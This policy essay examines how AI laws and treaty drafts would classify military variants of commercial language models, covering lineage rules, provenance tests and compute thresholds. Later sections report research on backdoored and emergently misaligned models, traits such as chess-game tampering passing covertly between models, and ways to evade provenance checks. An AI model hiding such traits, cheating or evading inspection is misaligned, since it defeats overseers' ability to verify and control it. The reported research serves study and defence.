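Read literally, the Act could therefore exempt the army's system while still regulating the weights inside it. A government could reasonably reply that the first sentence of Article 2(3) is not limited to systems. Under that sentence, the Act does not affect member states' powers over national security, whatever kind of entity they entrust with the task. This argument would be strong for a model that a company had retrained and delivered only for national security work, but much weaker for a base model already on public sale, because regulating the commercial release does not stop the state from doing anything.

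The Act's approach is also of limited use to a treaty that restricts training. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development on a model before anyone puts it on the market or into service, except for testing in real-world conditions. So even where the Act covers the base model, its rules mainly apply to products that companies release. A company could train a very large model for an army, keep it off the market, and have a good case that the Act never applied. A treaty meant to stop dangerous training runs would need to cover that training.

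Few other laws raise the question. In *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) surveyed the EU and nineteen other jurisdictions that have no frontier developer of their own. They found that prohibitions address uses of a system nearly four times as often as its capabilities. Outside the EU, none of these jurisdictions legally requires developers to evaluate their models. Where the law has no rules for models, a military exemption makes no difference to a base model.

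Schwab and colleagues point out that every system built on a model inherits the capabilities that model gained in training. A law that regulates only applications does not address the capabilities that a bank's chatbot and an army's planning tool share when both are built on the same model.

### The Council of Europe's two exemptions

The Council of Europe's AI convention is a treaty that treats national security and national defence differently. Under Article 3(2), a state "shall not be required" to apply the convention to activities related to protecting its national security interests, though it may choose to. Those activities must still be consistent with international law, including the state's human rights obligations, and respect democratic institutions and processes. Article 3(4) excludes matters of national defence from the convention without conditions, and states have no choice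 about this. The Council's 1949 founding statute had already excluded national defence from the organisation's remit.

A variant can fall under both provisions. Claude Gov, for example, was made for both intelligence and defence customers. If an intelligence agency used it, the optional exemption would apply, though the agency's government could still choose to apply the convention. If an army used the same weights to plan an operation, the convention would not cover that use at all. As in the EU, classification depends on the activity, so one model can have two statuses at the same time.

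Neither clause addresses the base model. The convention regulates "activities within the lifecycle" of AI systems, which is broad enough to include development, but it has no separate category for models, and its exemptions lack the EU's word "exclusively". The text therefore supports two arguments about a training run that served both banks and an intelligence agency. A government could argue that the run was "related to" its national security interests and so wholly exempt. An opponent could reply that a run intended mainly for commercial sale is a commercial activity, whoever buys a copy later.

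The dispute might never arise, because Article 3(3) of the convention excludes research and development on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing or similar activity could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The convention is meant to protect people from harmful uses of AI, and the origin of a model's weights seldom matters for that purpose.

### Treaty drafts with no military exemption

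The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would ban the largest training runs, and none of its fifteen articles exempts the military. Each government would promise not to conduct such runs itself and not to permit anyone in its jurisdiction to conduct them, so the ban would bind defence ministries and companies equally. If anyone exceeded the limits without permission, the other parties would presume that the aim was superintelligence. A state therefore could not defend an oversized run by showing, for example, that it wanted a better logistics planner.

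Under the treaty, a government version would need advance approval if making it took a medium-sized training run, including a run that retrained an existing model. The developer would have to give the treaty's technical body all its training code and supervised access to all its data. American and Chinese inspectors would both have to be at the site and consent in writing. If the Pentagon wanted a model retrained on its own documents and the run was large enough to need approval, a Chinese official could refuse permission.

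Scher and colleagues anticipated part of this problem. Their commentary lists classified data among the material that access logs and other controls should protect, and inspectors could not take data away from the site. Still, either government seems unlikely to accept these terms for its intelligence files. Many variants might escape the requirement, since small runs need no approval.

Under the draft, the technical body may make exceptions and authorise larger runs for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other activities that its director considers safe. Military systems are not listed. A government could ask to have one treated as safe, but the United States and China would each hold a veto.

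Monitoring arrangements for a group of chips may also vary with its "sensitivity as relevant to national security", so a military data centre might have more automated checks and fewer foreign inspectors. According to the commentary, armies and intelligence agencies may want no monitoring at all, but the parties would still have to verify that no prohibited work was happening at these sites. It also says that unequal treatment could damage the agreement if some members thought it unfair.

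So the parties would still have to identify sensitive military sites, but a mistake would matter much less. It would give a data centre the wrong kind of inspection, whereas a mistake under a military exemption could leave a training run outside the treaty. The parties would also be classifying buildings and chips, which is easier than classifying weights that someone can copy from one building to another.

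Scher and colleagues note in passing that other agreements might prefer to treat AI data centres as military facilities because of the threat they could pose. If a treaty classified every large data centre this way and also exempted military facilities, inspectors would have little left to check.

Finke imagines that the NATO members and China have signed a similar cap. He says little about scope and does not propose a military exemption, but he assumes that the use of systems at least as powerful as today's would probably remain unrestricted. An army could then keep using the versions it already had, but any new training run would count towards the same cap as a commercial one.

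Finke also considers limiting AI by what it can do, for example by restricting systems that can copy themselves autonomously or carry out cyberattacks at a certain level. Such a rule would apply to a base model and its variants separately, based on how each performed. If retraining gave the army's copy a forbidden ability, that copy would breach the rule and the bank's would not. Finke regards such limits as unsolved for now, partly because nobody can define capability levels that developers could not game.

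Under either proposal, a state that could not accept limits on its military models could withdraw if extraordinary events threatened its most important interests. Finke recommends four months' notice. Scher and colleagues require twelve, and the departing state would have to give up its large chip clusters or make them permanently unusable. A government that wanted to protect a particular military project might find it easier to hide the project than to withdraw, which is one reason Scher and colleagues' draft includes inspections at 24 hours' notice and protections for whistleblowers.

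### A proposal for civilian AI only

Trager, Harack, Reuel and colleagues took the opposite course in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), an early and influential plan. They proposed an international organisation that would certify countries, rather than companies or individual models, for meeting agreed standards of AI oversight. Countries would then refuse imports of goods whose supply chains involved AI from an uncertified country. They based the plan on civil aviation, where international bodies audit national regulators.

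Leaving out military AI makes such a plan easier for governments to accept, but somebody still has to decide which systems are civilian. A national regulator could treat a shared training run as military and exempt it, or treat it as civilian because the company meant to sell the result. The trade sanction favours treating it as civilian, because once a company builds the model into goods for export, importing countries have a reason to ask how the company's home country supervised the model's development, regardless of who else received a copy. The sanction would not help with a model that never entered trade.

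### What the United States and China agreed in 2026

The United States and China, the two governments whose consent matters most, have discussed military AI but have published nothing that would determine whether a model counts as military. In September 2026, after a summit, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said afterwards that they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but did not explain what these were, while China, in its account, called for keeping AI "always under human control", as Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026).

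Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said, more specifically, that the two leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America, in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026), noted that this commitment did not appear in any written statement released after the talks. An earlier understanding, which Scher and colleagues date to 2024, restricted AI control of nuclear weapons.

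Both commitments concern what commanders do with AI. They apply whether an officer uses an unmodified commercial chatbot or a model built entirely for war, so neither government needed to define a military model. They would need a definition if the "joint guardrails" included limits on training and one government asked for a military exemption. No text published from the talks defines a military model.

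### One shared model under each text

The table applies these texts to the company from the earlier example, which trains one model, sells it to banks and retrains a copy for an army.

| Text | The army's version | The shared base model | Is the question settled? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Outside, if its purposes are exclusively military | Probably covered once on sale in the EU | Mostly, for released models; not for training runs |
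| Council of Europe convention | Outside for defence; optional for national security | Not addressed | No |
| Trager and colleagues' proposal | Outside, if it is not civilian | Depends on what states call civilian | No |
| Scher and colleagues' draft | Covered; lighter inspection possible at sensitive sites | Covered | Avoided, because there is no exemption |
| Finke's assumed agreement | New training counts towards the cap | Covered by the same cap | Avoided, because there is no exemption |
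| US–China statements, autumn 2026 | Humans must be involved in military decisions | Not addressed | No |

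## Should a variant take the legal status of the model it came from?

The EU's AI Act and the Council of Europe's convention classify an army's system by how people use it. A lineage test would instead classify it by the model it came from. This is appealing for a treaty that restricts training, because the largest training run usually happens before the army receives anything.

### A family tree of models

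Drafters could write a lineage test as a rule about a family tree, in which arrows point from each model to any earlier models its developer used to make it. A weights arrow means the developer copied another model's weights and changed them. An output arrow means the developer trained the new model on another model's answers or predictions, a practice called distillation. An inspector who follows the weights arrows eventually reaches a model whose training started from random numbers.

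The treaty also needs a rule for how variants inherit legal status. Under a pass-down rule, every model made from a civilian base model is also civilian, so the army's retrained copy would have the same status as the banks' version. Under an exit rule, a variant starts with its parent's status but can be classified separately if it meets a stated condition, such as a certain amount of further training.

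Under a pass-back rule, a base model becomes military if one of its variants is. The company in the earlier example relied on this idea to keep inspectors away from its initial run. Adding a general rule that descendants share their parent's status would be worse, because the banks' version would then become military too. A pass-back rule is defensible only if armed forces are the base model's sole customers, and then it is hardly needed.

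Drafters would also have to decide at what point in a model's development civilian status begins. For example, Anthropic may have made Claude Gov from a partly trained copy of the model that became its commercial product. In that case, a rule that started from the finished commercial product would not cover Claude Gov, while one that started from the initial training run would cover both models.

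### The case for following descent

Pre-training is the most expensive step in making a model and the hardest to hide. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) reports that fine-tuning and other ways of adapting a model need orders of magnitude less computing power. Many dangerous abilities are also general. A model that can find flaws in a bank's software can probably find them in an enemy's, whether or not an army has retrained it.

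A pass-down rule would also greatly reduce the inspection needed. Inspectors could examine the initial run once and rely on their findings for every version that the company later sold to a ministry or an intelligence agency. They might never need to enter a military network, which would make the rule easier for governments to accept. If somebody found a serious flaw in the base model after the inspection, the parties could use the family tree to identify other models that might have it. Nikolić and colleagues give this as one of the main reasons for tracing a model's origins.

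The argument from cost is weaker than it was, because companies now use a larger share of their compute after pre-training. A more basic problem is that a developer can add a new ability cheaply. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a Qwen model from the Chinese company Alibaba to count letters in short texts. After 39,600 examples, its accuracy rose from 27.3 percent to 97.6 percent. They also taught the model to predict the outputs of a small, randomly generated neural network. Before training, only 0.1 percent of its answers had the right format. After 50,000 examples, its predictions explained 92 percent of the variation in the outputs.

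These are toy tasks, and teaching a model to plan a cyberattack is surely harder. But inspectors who had tested only the base model would have reported that it couldn't do either task. One inspection of the base model can cover the abilities its variants inherit, but not the ones they learn afterwards.

### What models inherit

A retrained copy starts as an identical file and keeps whatever later training does not remove, which seems to be a good deal. Nikolić and colleagues compared almost 500 adapted models with their possible parents by checking how often they gave the same answers. The true parent was the closest match for 93 percent of the adapted models in one collection and 89 percent in the other.

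Traces in the weights can last even longer. Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, examined Llemma, whose developers had trained Meta's Llama 2 on another 750 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). That is 37.5 percent as many as Llama 2 was first trained on, yet the weights still showed that Llemma came from Llama 2. Such traces are good evidence of descent, but they do not show that any particular dangerous ability survived.

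Models can also inherit traits through output arrows, an effect called "subliminal learning" that Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual procedure. The experimenters instruct a "teacher" model to love cats, for example, and have it continue sequences of random-looking numbers. They discard every answer that contains anything except numbers. They then fine-tune a "student" model on the remaining sequences, without showing it the instruction about cats, and ask it to name its favourite animal. The student sometimes says it prefers cats.

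Cloud and colleagues found that a preference for owls passed between models made from the same base but not, for example, from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. Dubiński and colleagues found the same pattern with the ability to count letters. They had their letter-counting teacher answer 11,000 unrelated requests, removed anything about letters or spelling, and trained a fresh copy of the same Qwen model on the answers. The copy's accuracy rose from 27.3 percent to 44.1 percent. A control student, trained on answers from an ordinary Qwen model, scored 26.6 percent. When the researchers confined training to one type of layer in both teacher and student, the student reached 59.8 percent.

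They then trained Nemotron, a model with a different base, on the Qwen teacher's answers. It scored 9.5 percent, against 9.3 percent for its control. Nemotron could learn the task, since it reached 80.9 percent when they trained it on letter counting directly. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) also found no transfer of animal preferences between Qwen and another model, OLMo, in either direction. Qwen students trained on numbers from an OLMo teacher that favored cats chose cats 1.2 percent of the time, compared with 2.0 percent before training.

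Later work has shown that traits can also pass unnoticed between models from different families, which weakens the scientific basis for a lineage test. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) ran thousands of training runs on small models, varying what teacher and student had in common. When both came from the same model, 97 percent of the students showed a stronger preference for the teacher's animal than any control student did. Among those students, the median gain was 35.3 percentage points. When teacher and student had different architectures, 14 percent beat every control, with a median gain of 2.5 points. This effect is much weaker, but too frequent to be chance.

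A shared base gave no consistent advantage when Tang and colleagues gave the student the teacher's probabilities for each possible next word, which contain more information than the teacher's chosen words. With this method, a preference passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairings.

Researchers also disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief and colleagues consider it a fragile by-product of LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. In one test, a student mentioned wolves in 50.4 percent of its answers with the system prompt used in training, but in only 12.9 percent with no system prompt. The effect disappeared when they retrained all the weights. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, corrected part of that account by tuning the training settings separately for each size of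 LoRA. In their main test, a student with the smallest LoRA named the teacher's animal 87 percent of the time, compared with 3 percent for a fully retrained student. But they found that full retraining can also pass on the trait with far more data, and they saw weak transfer between different base models.

A treaty could reasonably presume that models with a common base share hidden traits, but it should not presume that a model with a different base has inherited none. Most of these experiments concern harmless preferences, although Dubiński and colleagues also passed on a tendency to cheat at chess by tampering with the game. Student models trained only on number sequences from a cheating teacher model tried to cheat in 58.3 percent of games, compared with 10.9 percent for the original model.

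### Laws that follow descent

California's vetoed bill, SB 1047, would have used an exit rule. It would have applied to very large "covered models" and to each "covered model derivative". Derivatives could be unmodified copies, according to the text in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*. In the July 2024 version, as summarised by the law firm Foley & Lardner (2024), they also included copies with post-training other than fine-tuning and copies fine-tuned with less than a set amount of compute. A copy fine-tuned with more compute than that no longer counted as a derivative.

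The bill would have barred developers from releasing a covered model or a derivative for commercial or public use if there was an unreasonable risk that it would cause or enable critical harm. The safety rules would have applied to altered copies because of their origin, and no one would have had to decide whether a copy was civilian. Foley & Lardner pointed out that the bill did not mention private use, so it was unclear how it applied to companies that kept models in-house. The same uncertainty might have extended to a ministry that adapted a published model for its own staff.

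Military status also carries over from one item to another under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), the US State Department's rules for exporting military goods. According to guidance quoted in Export Compliance Daily's *DDTC Issues ITAR Guidance on 'See-Through Rule'* (2020), a controlled component does "not lose its identity" when a manufacturer builds it into a larger product. The Export Compliance Training Institute gives the example of a commercial aircraft that falls entirely under the arms rules because it contains a single controlled part. The Commerce Department's separate export rules generally classify an item as a whole rather than by its parts.

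The closest equivalent to a controlled part in a government variant would be a LoRA file that the company had trained on army data and added to an unchanged base model. If the file were a controlled article, the see-through rule would bring the combined model under control. It would not affect the banks' copy, just as an airliner without the military part stays outside the arms rules, so it does not support a pass-back rule. The see-through rule is also hard to apply if the company retrains all the weights, because there is then no separate military part to identify.

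A treaty with a military exemption could not safely copy ITAR's see-through rule, under which one military part makes a whole product military. Adding a military part brings more restrictions under ITAR, so manufacturers have no reason to add one unnecessarily. Under the treaty, military status would bring relief from inspection, so a company could avoid inspection by adding a small file trained on army documents. To be as cautious as ITAR, drafters would have to treat mixed products as civilian.

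### Checking descent without the developer's word

To avoid inspection under a pass-down rule, a company or government might deny that an army's model came from a commercial one. Researchers have developed several ways to check such a claim.

The most reliable methods compare weights. An engineer could reorder a neural network's hidden units, along with their connections, without changing the model's answers. Two models that started from different random numbers have their units in unrelated orders, but a fine-tuned copy normally keeps its parent's order. Zhu and colleagues match the most similar units in two models and check whether they are in the same positions. Their test gives a p-value, the probability that unrelated models would match at least this well, so an inspector can choose an acceptable rate of false alarms in advance.

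Zhu and colleagues tried the method on 21 models with the Llama 2 architecture, which made 210 pairs, and correctly identified all 69 related pairs. A developer could defeat this version simply by shuffling the units after fine-tuning, so they built a second test that realigns the units first and also works on models with different architectures. Unlike the first, it doesn't give exact p-values, but it separated related pairs from 141 unrelated ones, even after the researchers retrained whole layers from scratch to imitate a developer trying to hide a model's origin.

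An inspector needs both sets of weights for either test. Anthropic itself trains each replacement for Claude Gov, so it presumably holds both sets at that point, and inspectors could compare them on its premises. Inspectors would still have to establish that the armed forces later installed the same file. The government might also object that the altered weights contain traces of classified documents.

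Other methods need only a model's answers. Nikolić and colleagues send thousands of short random prompts to a suspect model and a possible parent, and record how often both produce the same next token. They compare that rate with how often the suspect agrees with unrelated "control" models. In tests on more than 600 models, 5 to 10 percent of the relationships they reported were false, and they missed 10 to 20 percent of the real ones. An inspector who already suspected a particular parent would get fewer false alarms, because nearly all the relationships reported in that case were real.

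This would reveal little about the army's work, because the inspector would see only one token in reply to each meaningless prompt. When the prompts were better chosen, 500 of them were enough. But the largest models in the study had 4 billion parameters, far fewer than a frontier model has. The results also depend on the control models. When Nikolić and colleagues picked only four at random for their more varied collection, precision fell below 10 percent. They did not test the method against developers who deliberately disguised a model's origins.

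*Stemma* (2026) describes a method in which the inspector needs the base model's scores for each possible next token, but only ordinary text from the suspect model. This could suit a treaty under which the company cooperated and the army agreed only to share its model's answers to test questions. The method treats two deployments as related even if they have different configurations, which is useful for government variants with their own prompts and filters. It too assumes that nobody has adapted the suspect model to evade the test.

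| Method | Access needed | Reported errors | Deliberate evasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight comparison by Zhu and colleagues, same architecture | Both models' weights | Found all 69 related pairs among 210 | Shuffling the hidden units defeats it |
| Weight comparison by Zhu and colleagues, any architecture | Both models' weights | Separated related pairs from 141 unrelated ones | Survived several simulated attempts |
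| Output comparison by Nikolić and colleagues | Answers from both models | 5–10% of reported relationships false; 10–20% of real ones missed | Not tested |

The weakness of the output methods is a serious problem for a treaty, because a government that wanted to hide a model's descent would have every reason to evade them. It could also connect inspectors to a different model. Weight comparison is much harder to evade, but it requires access to the weights, which is the kind of access governments are least likely to grant.

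Drafters can't use any of these methods to decide when a variant should leave the family under an exit rule. Further training doesn't change which model a variant came from, and Llemma's origins were still detectable in its weights after very extensive retraining. If variants could leave only when inspectors no longer recognised their parent models, few would ever qualify honestly, and the best way to qualify would be to disguise the weights. An exit rule would need a different condition, such as how much training the company had added or what the variant could now do.

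### Models trained on another model's outputs

A defence contractor could train a new model on millions of answers from a commercial model, starting from random weights rather than the commercial model's weights. Zhu and colleagues deliberately count such a model as independent, so comparing weights would not reveal the connection. Comparing outputs might, but two models can also give similar answers because their developers used similar data.

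It would be impractical to pass a model's legal status to every model that its outputs helped develop. Feng and colleagues point out that developers now use language models to write training data, filter it, label preferences and judge answers. Many new models would therefore descend from several companies' products at once, and a single product with military status could spread that status across much of the industry.

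It would also be a mistake to ignore links between a model and another model trained on its outputs, because developers use this method, called distillation, to transfer useful abilities. If the contractor's own training run was large enough, a treaty would cover it whether or not inspectors knew which model supplied the outputs. But without tracing those links, the treaty would miss a run below its size limit that produced a strong model by training on the outputs of an inspected one.

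A student model can learn more from its teacher's probabilities than from the words its teacher chooses. When Dubiński and colleagues trained a student only on the chosen words, it learned the format for predicting the random network's outputs but nothing about the outputs themselves. When they used the teacher's probabilities for its 32 most likely next tokens, the student's predictions explained 38 percent of the variation in those outputs. Teacher and student had the same base, so the result may not apply to a contractor's new model. Still, a treaty could sensibly require developers to declare training on another model's probabilities. Such training often needs the cooperation of the company that owns the other model. Ordinary text from a public chatbot is too common for a treaty to require the same declaration.

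Ordinary text can still carry a bias from one model to another, however. Draganov and colleagues showed in 2026 that this happens even between unrelated families, such as Gemma and GPT, and even after experimenters remove every explicit reference to the bias from the answers. In *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer*, Jürß and Liò (2026) tried to detect such biases by comparing whole datasets with clean answers to the same prompts. When an unbiased copy of the teacher, the model that wrote the dataset, supplied the clean answers, their best method identified the topic of the bias in 97 percent of cases, with a false positive rate of 7 percent. When they did not know which model was the teacher, it identified the topic in 57 percent of cases, with a false positive rate of 11 percent.

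An inspector could use this method only with access to the training data. Each dataset in the experiment also had a single bias throughout, while a real dataset might contain several biases, or only a few affected answers. For now, an inspector would depend heavily on the developer's records to learn which models had supplied the data.

### Merged models

Developers can also combine the weights of two or more models, so a merged model can have one civilian and one military parent. A pass-down rule for civilian status would make the merged model civilian, while the see-through rule would make it military. Either result would work if the treaty states which parent's status applies. In a treaty with a military exemption, the civilian parent's status should apply, because otherwise a company could exempt a commercial model from inspection by merging it with a small military one.

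Inspectors would have a fair chance of recognising a model assembled from intact pieces of existing models. Zhu and colleagues found the layers that StripedHyena-7B shares with Mistral-7B, and identified which layers of Meta's Llama 3.1-8B each layer of the smaller Llama 3.2-3B came from. With this detail, a regulator could in theory apply different rules to different parts of a model.

A developer can instead average the weights of two models, so that nearly every number in the merged file comes partly from each parent. Developers mostly average models that already share a base, such as two fine-tuned copies of the same commercial model. A rule that based legal status on the initial training run would handle those merges easily, because both parents would already have the base model's status.

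### Civilian releases that draw on military variants

A company might also use what it learned from a military variant in its next commercial model. There seems to be no documented case of this, although the Pentagon's July 2025 contracts do not rule it out.

If the company builds a new commercial model from the military variant's weights, a rule that passed down military status would exempt from the treaty a product that anyone could buy. Only civilian status should therefore pass down automatically. The State Department would worry instead that the commercial release might expose military information, and it could apply export controls regardless of the treaty.

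If the company trains the new model on the variant's answers, the link is an output arrow. The experiments on subliminal learning suggest that removing military subjects from those answers might not remove every trait of the variant. In another test by Dubiński and colleagues, the teacher answered in French whenever a prompt contained a female name. Students trained on its number sequences answered in French to 23.5 percent of such prompts, and never to prompts with male names. The teacher and students again shared a base, so a commercial successor that began with a new initial training run would probably inherit less.

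The company might instead reuse only knowledge. Its engineers could learn from the military work that a certain training method makes a model better at analysing satellite images, then use that method to train the next commercial model. No weights or answers would pass between the two models, so the family tree would have no arrow between them and none of the provenance tests would link them. A treaty could require the company to record which methods it reused from military work, but inspectors could check those records only if the armed forces let them see that work.

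## How much extra training would make a variant a new model?

If a treaty lets a variant count as a new model, the drafters have to say when it becomes one. Under a compute test, this happens once the added training compute passes a set limit. The limit can be a ratio (added compute divided by the base model's compute) or an absolute number of operations. Several laws and drafts already contain both kinds of limit, although their drafters were not trying to separate military models from civilian ones.

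### A worked example

Engineers estimate the training compute of most large language models with a short formula:

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

For each token, training takes roughly two operations per parameter to make a prediction and four more to work out how to adjust the weights. Many large models use only some of their parameters for any one token, so only these "active" parameters count.

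Suppose the company trained the base model, which has 200 billion active parameters, on 40 trillion tokens, using 4.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. It then fine-tunes a copy on 1 billion tokens of army documents, about as much text as 7,500 full-length books. The fine-tuning adds 1.2 × 10²¹ FLOP, or 0.0025 percent of the base model's training compute.

The company would need about 13 trillion tokens to increase the model's training by one third. An army is unlikely to have that much useful text, so the company would have to add general data or a lot of reinforcement learning, in which the model generates most of the text itself.

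### Limits in existing texts

The best-known ratio is in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). Anyone who changes another provider's general-purpose model (a "downstream modifier") normally becomes the provider of a new model if the change used more than a third of the original training compute. If the modifier can't find out or estimate the original compute, a fixed limit applies instead, currently about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for models in the EU AI Act's highest risk class.

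The Commission expects few modifiers to cross the threshold, and its *General FAQ* describes such cases as "exceptional circumstances". The guidelines are not legally binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. According to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026), the Commission has been able to evaluate models and fine providers up to 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million since 2 August 2026.

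The one-third limit does not apply to the original provider. The Commission treats everything a provider does to a model after the start of the large pre-training run as part of the same model's lifecycle, including work that others do on the provider's behalf. Under these guidelines, Anthropic could double the compute used to train a Claude Gov model without making it a new model, but a defence ministry that did the same training itself could become the provider of a new one.

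That makes sense for the Commission, which wants to know who has to document and assess a model. It would be a weakness in a treaty, because a company and an army could choose the variant's status by choosing who ran the training. It can also be unclear who ran it, for example when a customer fine-tunes a model through the company's online service. In that case, the Commission would look at who controls the weights.

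The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues sets absolute limits on post-training. It would ban any run above 10²³ FLOP and require approval for any run above 10²² FLOP, whoever did the training. The ban is mainly aimed at existing models. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, the draft's limit for new models, and had published the weights of many of them. Governments could not stop people from using those models, but they could stop large modifications. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements and finds a separate post-training figure only in Scher and colleagues' draft.

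California's SB 1047 first set the threshold as a ratio, then as a fixed amount of compute. In an earlier version, a fine-tuned model stopped being a derivative once the fine-tuning took more than 25 percent of the original compute, as Zvi Mowshowitz showed in *SB 1047 Is Weakened*. A California Assembly committee's analysis gives a fixed threshold of 3 × 10²⁵ operations instead, and the text published by the Emerging Technology Observatory adds that the fine-tuning must have cost more than $10 million. The fixed threshold was 30 percent of the original compute for the smallest models the bill covered, which took 10²⁶ operations to train, but only 3 percent for a model trained with ten times as much compute.

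The bill's clause on lightly fine-tuned derivatives applied only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million, so read literally, it seems to have missed the cheapest changes. Another clause covered copies combined with other software and might have caught many of them.

The last example, a January 2025 US rule on AI exports, required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Published weights were exempt, and so were closed models derived from them without much extra training. Law firms described the limit on extra training differently. ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* gives it as 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations or 25 percent of the compute used to train the most advanced open-weight model, whichever is higher. Perkins Coie gives the same two figures joined only by "or". If the most advanced open-weight model had taken 4 × 10²⁶ operations and a company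 had added 5 × 10²⁵ to it, the result would have been exempt on the first reading and controlled on the second.

Under the U.S. Department of Commerce's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), extra training could bring an exempt model under control. But according to a note in the rule, foreign-made weights that needed a licence still needed one after fine-tuning or compression. The department later told its officials not to enforce the rule and announced that it would rescind it, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*.

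The table applies these limits to the worked example. The American limits were meant for larger base models, so their figures here indicate only the rough scale.

| Text | Limit on added training | Tokens needed | Share of base compute | Effect of crossing the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues' draft, approval | 10²² FLOP | 8.3 billion | 0.02% | Run needs approval |
| Scher and colleagues' draft, ban | 10²³ FLOP | 83 billion | 0.2% | Run is illegal |
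| European Commission's guidelines | One third of original compute | 13 trillion | 33% | Modifier takes on a provider's duties |
| US export rule, fixed figure | 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations | 21 trillion | 52% | Derived model can lose its exemption |
| SB 1047 | 3 × 10²⁵ operations and over $10 million | 25 trillion | 63% | Variant becomes a new covered model |

The highest limit is 3,000 times the lowest, and the army's billion-token variant is below all of them.

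### The case for counting compute

A company has to reserve chips and plan its data before a large training run, so it knows the approximate compute in advance and can declare it. Inspectors could compare the declared figure with the hardware without reading any army documents. They could not easily do that if the treaty defined a new model by what the variant knew or how it behaved. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit training based on what the finished system can do, but they point out that nobody can confidently predict this before training.

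The Commission had another reason to choose a ratio. Training on a given amount of data takes more compute in a larger model, so a fixed limit is stricter for large models. Scher and colleagues' limit of 10²³ FLOP would allow 83 billion tokens of post-training for the model in the example, but 830 billion for one with a tenth as many active parameters. With a ratio, the number of parameters cancels out and only the number of tokens matters. A ratio therefore suits the question of whether a variant is still the same model, but an absolute limit is better for a treaty aimed at powerful models, because a small percentage of an enormous training run can still be a lot of compute.

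*International Agreements on AI Safety* describes training compute as an "initial filter" for finding models that may be high-risk. Compute is well suited to that role. Using it to decide a variant's legal status is more demanding, because no one would then review the variants below the limit.

### How little training can change a model

Compute measures the amount of training, but even a small amount can change a model's behaviour a great deal. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 short programming exchanges in which a user asked for help and the assistant supplied code with a security flaw, without mentioning the flaw. They then asked the model open questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world.

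The fine-tuned model gave harmful or hostile answers, such as recommending that AI enslave humans, about 20 percent of the time on eight questions the researchers had selected. The original GPT-4o gave none. On a broader set of questions fixed in advance, the rate was about 6 percent, so the eight questions exaggerate how often an ordinary user would see such answers. The effect was also weaker in most of the open-weight models the researchers tried.

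The researchers trained other copies for comparison. Training on secure code did not have this effect. Training on the same flawed code also did not have it when the user had asked for the code for a computer security class, which suggests that the apparent intention behind the code mattered more than the code itself. They also trained a copy to write flawed code only when the request contained a particular phrase. That copy gave hostile answers when the phrase was present and almost none otherwise, so an inspector who did not know the phrase would probably have passed it.

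If each exchange was about 500 tokens long, the dataset contained 3 million tokens. Training the example model on it would take 3.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, less than a ten-millionth of the compute used to train the base model. Researchers have also found that a developer can weaken a model's refusals with little compute. The training needed to produce most of the known or likely differences between Claude Gov and commercial Claude could therefore be far below any limit in the table.

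A defender of the compute test could answer that training that uses little compute mostly redirects abilities the model already has. If so, inspecting the base model would still show roughly how dangerous its variants could be, however they behave. The argument is plausible for the hardest abilities but less so for narrow skills, such as the letter counting that Dubiński and colleagues taught. It also doesn't help a government that is worried about which requests a rival's model will carry out.

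The Commission's standard is a "significant change" in a model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. It uses extra training compute above one third of the original model's only as an indicator of such a change. The Commission gives reasons to expect a significant change above that threshold, but it doesn't show that modifications below it are insignificant. A new system prompt or filter adds no training compute.

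### Reinforcement learning and the ratio

The Commission set its ratio in 2025, when the compute used for post-training was growing quickly. DeepSeek's published figures show the change within one family of models. Training its V3 model took about 2.79 million chip-hours, including 5,000 (0.2 percent) for post-training. Turning the V3 base into R1, its reasoning model, took about 147,000 more chip-hours, or about 5 percent of V3's total, mostly for reinforcement learning. In December 2025, DeepSeek reported that its post-training compute budget for V3.2 was more than 10 percent of the compute used for pre-training.

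Other developers have gone much further. When xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025, it showed a chart in which reinforcement learning used about as much compute as pre-training. In March 2026 Lee Robinson of Cursor, a company that sells coding software, said that only about a quarter of the compute in its Composer 2 model came from the base, an open-weight model from Moonshot. If that is right, Cursor added about three times the original compute, nine times the Commission's limit of one third. These figures are not strictly comparable, because some count chip-hours or money and others count operations, but they all suggest that a well-funded modifier can now reach that limit.

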